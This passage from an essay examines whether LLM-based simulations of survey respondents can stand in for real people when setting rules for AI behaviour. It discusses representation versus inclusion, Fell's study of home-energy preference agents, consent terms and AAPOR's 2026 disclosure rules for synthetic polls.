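Recht doesn't object to using models for forecasts, but he thinks a measurement must refer to something that exists and has a quantity. The percentage of likely voters who would choose a candidate today is much less real than a count of ballots, and a survey doesn't settle what that percentage represents. Pollsters already mix measurement with prediction, since they use predictive models to correct for non-random samples. Recht suspects they could predict elections well without the interviews, but such a prediction would not be a measurement.

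Agents that predicted people's answers as accurately as a retest would give forecasters nearly everything they need. They would also work fairly well as an indirect measure of opinion, as long as someone kept checking their accuracy. Park and colleagues' interviews took place in June and July 2024, and an agent built from one represents the person as she was that summer. The underlying model is also limited by the date of its training data. A model trained on text from before 2018 would not have predicted how the Cambridge Analytica scandal changed social media users' views on privacy in March 2018.

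A developer that asks the public about model behavior often wants to give people a say, as well as to measure or forecast their views. When OpenAI had people rank responses and then revised its Model Spec, the rankings provided data and gave participants a small say in the rules. Accuracy has little to do with who should have a say. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that even real preferences are only evidence about how AI should behave, because a population may strongly support a discriminatory policy without making it just. Neuman therefore treats alignment as a problem of justified governance rather than of matching preferences. If that is right, a 52 percent majority for "disclose" doesn't prove that disclosure is the correct rule, but the other 48 percent may accept it if they had a fair chance to argue against it. A predicted 52 percent is equally good evidence of what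 people think, but it doesn't give the losing side that reason to accept the rule.

### What people lose when nobody asks them

The best-known case against replacing human participants with language models is *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), by William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and seven coauthors, four of them from Google DeepMind. They reviewed 13 papers and 3 commercial products that proposed or tested such replacements. Of these 16, 14 were presented as faster, eight as cheaper, eight as a way to make data more diverse, and six as a way to protect participants, for example by testing what to say to a suicidal person without involving one. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome practical faults such as invented facts and poor imitation of minorities, but they also raise objections that greater accuracy would not answer.

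In a 1969 essay on city planning, Sherry Arnstein argued that real participation has to respond to people's needs and also shift some power to those who lack it. Agnew and colleagues call the first representation and the second inclusion. An agent that predicts a person's answers perfectly might achieve a good deal of representation, if the developer acted on its answers. But it can't achieve inclusion, because the person it represents exercises no power and can no longer withhold her data, opt out, complain or resist.

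The nurse, for instance, might reject all four options in the tenant question and insist that the company fix the mold this week. She might ask who is paying for the study, or tell a newspaper about it. A good enough agent could predict such an objection, but the developer could delete the prediction and nobody outside would know. A real person's objection is harder to ignore because they can repeat it elsewhere.

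Agnew and colleagues think the loss is greatest for marginalized groups, which several of the proposals single out for simulation because data about them is scarce. If researchers have excluded a community for decades, simulating its members adds data but still excludes them. They may be happy to be simulated instead of participating, but researchers should ask them first.

People also change their minds in discussion, as participants did in the experiment on AI safety budgets when they argued for themselves. An agent might correctly predict that the nurse would switch from "disclose" to "warn" after hearing a landlord's side. But she hasn't heard it, so she still favors disclosure and has no reason to accept a compromise her agent reached without her. Nobody can hold her to it, either. If she had publicly backed a rule that lets companies keep inspection reports confidential, her neighbors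 could remind her of that when she wanted to see one. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which drew on respondent profiles from a Korean public deliberation, concludes that simulated participants should not stand in for a public in policy decisions.

Better predictions could make matters worse. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) imagines employers simulating whether a worker would join a union, and governments forecasting protest. The paper warns that institutions will prefer simulation when real participation would be slower, more expensive or more likely to meet resistance, though it does not object to simulation as such. A developer with agents that predict people accurately could use them to find the least popular rule it can get away with, rather than the rule most people want.

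The other objection of Agnew and colleagues is about understanding, and it seems weaker to me than the one about power would suggest.

A researcher can interpret a participant's rating of 2 out of 7 because she can imagine being in the participant's position. She would have no idea what the same rating meant if it came from an alien, and Agnew and colleagues doubt that anyone can imagine being a language model much better than being an alien. But an accurate agent's 2 is a prediction of the participant's 2, so the researcher can interpret it by imagining the participant's position. The objection is stronger against an agent's explanations, which may not be the participant's reasons even when the agent predicts the choice correctly.

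### Most people are never asked

All of this compares an agent with a real consultation, but for most people the alternative is no consultation. The Pew survey of June 2026 had 3,488 respondents, or roughly one American adult in 75,000. Nobody will probably ever ask the nurse how an AI model should treat tenants. The few people who answer surveys already speak for everyone else, and pollsters give extra weight to respondents from groups that seldom reply. If a stranger of her age and party can speak for the nurse without her permission, it is hard to see why a far more accurate agent can't.

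A survey can represent people it doesn't question partly because random sampling gives each of them a chance of selection, and whoever is selected can refuse or complain. A jury represents the public in much the same way, though no citizen has authorized any juror. But an ordinary survey has little authority. Ticking boxes for ten minutes gives respondents little power, so they lose little if simulations replace a survey about toothpaste. Tenants would lose a lot if simulations replaced a meeting where they could question the property company.

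Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply to Agnew and colleagues in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, pointing out that most objections to simulation concern its accuracy. They add that objections that would apply even to perfectly accurate simulations, such as that participation has inherent value, tend to be against replacing people entirely, which they have not seen anyone propose. (Jacy Reese Anthis also led the budget experiment, and one coauthor, Michael Bernstein, worked on the interview study.) Park and colleagues likewise write that their findings don't establish that simulated observations "can, or should, replace" human ones.

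Anthis, Liu and colleagues recommend using simulations for now in pilot studies, to find faults in a design before people take part, and in exploratory studies, where a mistake does little harm. They also want pilots to estimate the size of effects, which looks unwise given how much simulations exaggerate them. Their case for exploration is stronger. Research on people is expensive, so scholars in poor countries do less of it, and the results describe a rich Western minority. Some studies, such as a trial of a nationwide policy, are impossible with people.

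A developer could put 500 versions of the tenant question to agents simulating renters, landlords and parents of sick children, and find a conflict that its staff had missed. The agents' answers need no authority for this, because the developer can then take the conflict to real people. Simulation used this way may bring more people's concerns into the early stages, which usually involve only specialists.

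The claim that nobody wants full replacement is truer of the academic literature than of the market. Even in the literature, Agnew and colleagues quote one proposal that recommends language models "prior to or in the absence of human data". In March 2026 the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne came across more than one AI-generated "poll" in a single week. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains its policy of excluding them.

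### Can people vouch for their own agents?

An agent might acquire authority if the person it represents appointed it, as a shareholder appoints a proxy. This is the idea behind augmented democracy, in which software takes part in politics on each citizen's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), an agent must represent a citizen's preferences accurately enough before it can extend her participation. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) observes that work in this field has drifted from representing citizens toward simulating them. Unlike a simulation, a representative has a mandate from the citizen, but that mandate means little if citizens can't tell whether their agents represent them well.

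In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Michael Fell of University College London tested whether a prediction of someone's answer can carry the authority of the answer itself. Twelve people in the UK helped design agents that would represent them in decisions about home energy. As with the behavior of AI models, few people have firm views on this subject.

Each participant first answered questions about their values, personality, home and finances, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of the person. In an hour-long video interview, the participant corrected the description and added to it. One wanted the agent to know that she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows. Others toned down flattering statements about themselves. The participant then responded to three scenarios and saw how the agent had responded. If the responses differed substantially, Fell used the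 participant's comments to update the description and ran the test again. Some agents kept supporting a social tariff, a cheaper rate for households that struggle with their bills, until the description specifically included the participant's preference for other kinds of help.

Afterward, ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

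Fell then gave participants and agents a new set of scenarios separately. Some agents took the same side as their person every time, and others almost never did. There was only one case of strong support against strong opposition, but milder disagreement was common. Agents agreed with their people best on questions where the people agreed with one another, and those questions require the least knowledge of any individual.

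The agents were also more alike than the people. They never chose "neither", though some participants did, and they gave more "strong" answers. When the question called for a number, people's answers varied widely while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. Some agents took the opposite side from their person on a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power is available. In every such case, the agent was in favor and the person was against. The participants worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents, whose descriptions contained nothing about cars, emphasized the benefits to the grid.

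Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had seen only a few tests, most of which ended well because the agent got another try. People also tend to recognize themselves in vague descriptions, as readers of horoscopes do, and to like things they helped to make. The agents were also articulate, and several participants thought their agent's answer was better than their own. Some changed their view to match it, so agreement between a person and an agent can result from the person changing their mind.

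No participant could have discovered alone that the agents gave uniform answers. Suppose eight of twelve people support a proposal, but all twelve of their agents do. If each person sees only their own agent, eight find that it agrees with them and four find that it needs correcting. Someone has to compare all the answers to notice that the opposition has disappeared.

The study covered only twelve people and one model, so it can't show how common this is, and Fell warns against reading the numbers that way. Some of the mismatches may also have occurred because people answer inconsistently on an unfamiliar subject. But the study is a good reason to discount satisfaction as evidence of accuracy, including in the budget experiment.

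The nurse could instead approve each answer before it counts. An approved answer would have her authority because it would in effect be her own. But the researcher would have to reach her for every question, which removes most of the savings, and she might approve an answer because it sounds better than anything she would have said. Asking for her own answer first would reduce that risk. Fell's participants mostly wanted a similar arrangement at the start, with an agent that gives advice and acts only with permission.

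### Consent and control

Park and colleagues worked with Stanford University's ethics board for more than six months on what to tell participants. By their account, participants learned that their data would help build models that simulate how they might behave or answer survey questions, and that other researchers might get access to it for academic purposes. The researchers replaced names with pseudonyms but warned that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and that more powerful models might later infer more from the same interview. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the researchers will honor deletion requests as best they can for 25 years. Stanford holds all the data. Several of the researchers have since cofounded simulation companies, but neither the interviews nor the agents may be used commercially.

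These terms are careful, but they cover only the use of data. Agreeing to be simulated is different from authorizing an agent to speak for you. The nurse could have accepted all of the terms without knowing that someone would ask her agent about mold reports. Deleting a transcript from a prompt is simple, but removing its influence from a fine-tuned model generally means training the model again.

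Fell's participants could have their agent's description changed or deleted at any time. Most were comfortable with academics, companies and government using their agents. They generally preferred to give broad consent once, then be told about each use and be able to opt out. They were divided on whether they should be paid. People whose data is used to build a twin without meaningful consent, which *Cognitive Digital Twins* calls a "shadow twin", have none of these choices.

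Commercial simulation is growing quickly. FiftyPlusOne reports that Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 and that the survey company Qualtrics now lets clients combine synthetic and human panels on one platform. The research consultancy Naxion, in *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* (2026), complains that vendors of simulated respondents offer little access for systematic testing, so most evaluators have to generate their own. Some established pollsters are staying out, including Pew, which does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*.

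The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its rules in June 2026. AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) counts only human beings as participants, not digital twins. Researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". They must disclose how they generated simulated responses and how many human responses they collected, and tell readers clearly when a sample mixes the two. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) lists explaining how artificial samples were made as a new requirement. In August, after an organization admitted to inventing polls as a "social experiment", AAPOR (2026) said that legitimate polls are based on responses from the public.

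When researchers share identifiable data for another purpose, AAPOR's code requires them to pass on the conditions that participants set. Rothschild and colleagues go further and want consent to account for later reuse and for what AI might infer from the data. They see particularly serious risks in using synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labeled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. But their guidance is for people who create surveys, not for vendors, and the code binds only AAPOR members, though AAPOR expects everyone in the field to follow it.

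Disclosure rules of this kind mainly protect the people who read the results. Readers learn from the label that the nurse's answer is a prediction, but she will not know what her agent answered unless somebody tells her.
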